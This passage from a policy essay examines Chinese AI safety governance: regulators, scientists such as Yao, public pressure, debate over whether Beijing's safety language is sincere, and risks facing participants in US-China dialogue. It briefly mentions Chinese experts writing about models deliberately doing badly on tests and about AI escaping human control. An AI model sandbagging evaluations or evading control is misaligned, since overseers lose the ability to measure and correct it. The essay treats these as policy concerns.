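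Emergency planning has moved more slowly. The State Council's revised national emergency plan of February 2025 mentions AI safety, but the response guidelines covered in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025) barely address frontier risks. Newer rules may go further. *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that regulators are writing requirements that would leave users in charge of what AI agents do. In November 2026, officials described plans for standards covering AI from development to deployment, though AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable.

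### Pressure from inside China

Senior scientists can say alarming things about AI in public. At a government-backed conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao said that AI could become a far more powerful species and that "we are going to be eliminated" if people did nothing. Yao is the only Turing Award winner working in China, and Xi has publicly praised his research. A junior researcher might not have the same freedom.

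Journalists and internet users have more influence over harms that people can already see. Face-swapping videos caught the public's attention in the late 2010s and led regulators to consider the threat of deepfakes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). In 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps' algorithms pushed riders to take serious risks. After a public outcry, regulators included protections for such workers in their rules on recommendation algorithms.

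Courts can help individuals too. A law lecturer, Guo Bing, sued a Hangzhou wildlife park that required visitors to use facial recognition, and in 2021 an appeal court ordered it to delete his facial data. The Supreme People's Court issued general rules on facial recognition that summer. But Guo had already suffered a wrong, and a possible future catastrophe has no such plaintiff. A court would also be very unlikely to overrule the party on a national priority.

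Officials' fear of disorder may be a stronger reason for caution. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Lee notes that Chen started with political security and warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could cause unrest. An adviser can use this fear to argue that the party should not release systems it cannot control. But the same argument supports censorship and surveillance, which foreign advocates would not want to strengthen.

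### Whether Chinese leaders take catastrophic risk seriously

People who believe Chinese leaders take the dangers of AI seriously can point to many official statements. MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI work, collects them in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In 2023 China's UN ambassador said that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called reckless competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a probable danger that people ignore. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that he also compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can safely accelerate.

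Sceptics reply that such language is useful to Beijing whether or not anyone believes it. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that Chinese officials have so far treated model safety mainly as a matter of protecting the regime, and that China's proposals at the UN win it friends in developing countries and help its companies by spreading Chinese standards. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) adds that the party's political goals severely limit what Chinese scientists and companies can do. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official and a foreign scientist can easily agree on a sentence but mean different things by it.

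The timing of China's AI safety frameworks is evidence against the claim that safety language is mainly for foreigners. Sheehan and Singer found that TC260 released its 2025 framework during a domestic cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly met the following week and would have been a much better place to address foreigners. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the 2026 version came out at the same domestic event. Regime security does not fully explain the safety language either, because the Chinese experts also wrote about models deliberately doing badly on tests, which a censor has little reason to care about.

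However, Chinese institutions that take AI risks seriously don't necessarily give them priority. TC260 also described promoting innovation as the "first task" of AI governance. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but rated it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. The government wants adoption of next-generation devices and AI agents to exceed 90 per cent by 2030. Lee concludes that the Chinese experts who worry most about frontier AI have much less authority than the security and industrial agencies.

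On 14 September 2026, the day TC260 published its warnings about self-improving AI, China's foreign ministry attacked Dario Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), the analyst Lian Jye Su said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Amodei had presented AI as a race between democracies and authoritarian states, so a Chinese official could reject his proposal without denying the danger. However, Beijing did not offer a slowdown on its own terms either.

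The best test of the government's sincerity would be a decision that sacrifices other goals, such as delaying a powerful Chinese model because it might escape control. There is no well-known case of the government doing this. Present evidence suggests that some officials and many advisers worry about catastrophic risk. Their concern has led to guidance and testing but has not yet visibly slowed development.

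Dialogue may also give Beijing cover, since a joint statement makes China look responsible without binding it to anything. Such statements should therefore not count as concessions, but this concern does little to justify ending the talks. Wong and Fedasiuk themselves want Washington to participate more actively in international talks so that China does not write the rules alone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, sees little willingness in China to make and keep strong commitments, but thinks the risks will eventually require cooperation.

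### Risks to participants and dependence on a few people

Chinese experts who meet foreigners risk suspicion from their own government. Since July 2023 a broader counter-espionage law has covered any documents or data related to national security, without defining them precisely. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. A foreign organiser who asks for details about a laboratory's safety failures could therefore put a Chinese colleague in danger. Discussing published research is safer but makes the talks less informative.

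In April 2026 Xue Lan and Zeng Yi appeared by video on a Capitol Hill panel hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough. Wong and Fedasiuk described the two men as involved in Beijing's governance efforts and said they were "touting China's contributions". Xue and Zeng's closeness to the state might let them influence Chinese policy, but it also makes them less credible to Americans.

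American restrictions also make contact harder. In 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to send them technology. The academy belongs to CnAISDA and had helped hold the IDAIS meeting in Beijing. The rules allow conversation and the exchange of published research, but they can lead a cautious university or company to avoid contact altogether.

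In an article on the renewed official talks, CISS argued that the main obstacle was now political rather than technical, and that Washington should avoid new sanctions before the talks. A Chinese institute would naturally oppose sanctions. The leaders' reported agreement in Shenzhen, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls, shows that restrictions don't always stop governments from talking. They may do more harm to unofficial contacts, which have less protection. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also reports American accusations that China has stolen AI technology. These accusations give American laboratories another reason to avoid such contacts.

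The law on foreign organisations makes it hard for foreigners to get around these problems by setting up their own groups in China, so they depend on a handful of hosts. Yao, Xue, Zeng, Zhang and Fu appear repeatedly in the dialogues, the joint papers and CnAISDA, whose listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. If one of them retired or fell out of favour, several routes would weaken at once. None is known to have the regular access to Xi that Velikhov had to Gorbachev.

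Yao, the most prominent of them, turns 80 in December 2026. In March 2026, the organisers of IDAIS took a delegation to the college he runs at Tsinghua to discuss AI safety.
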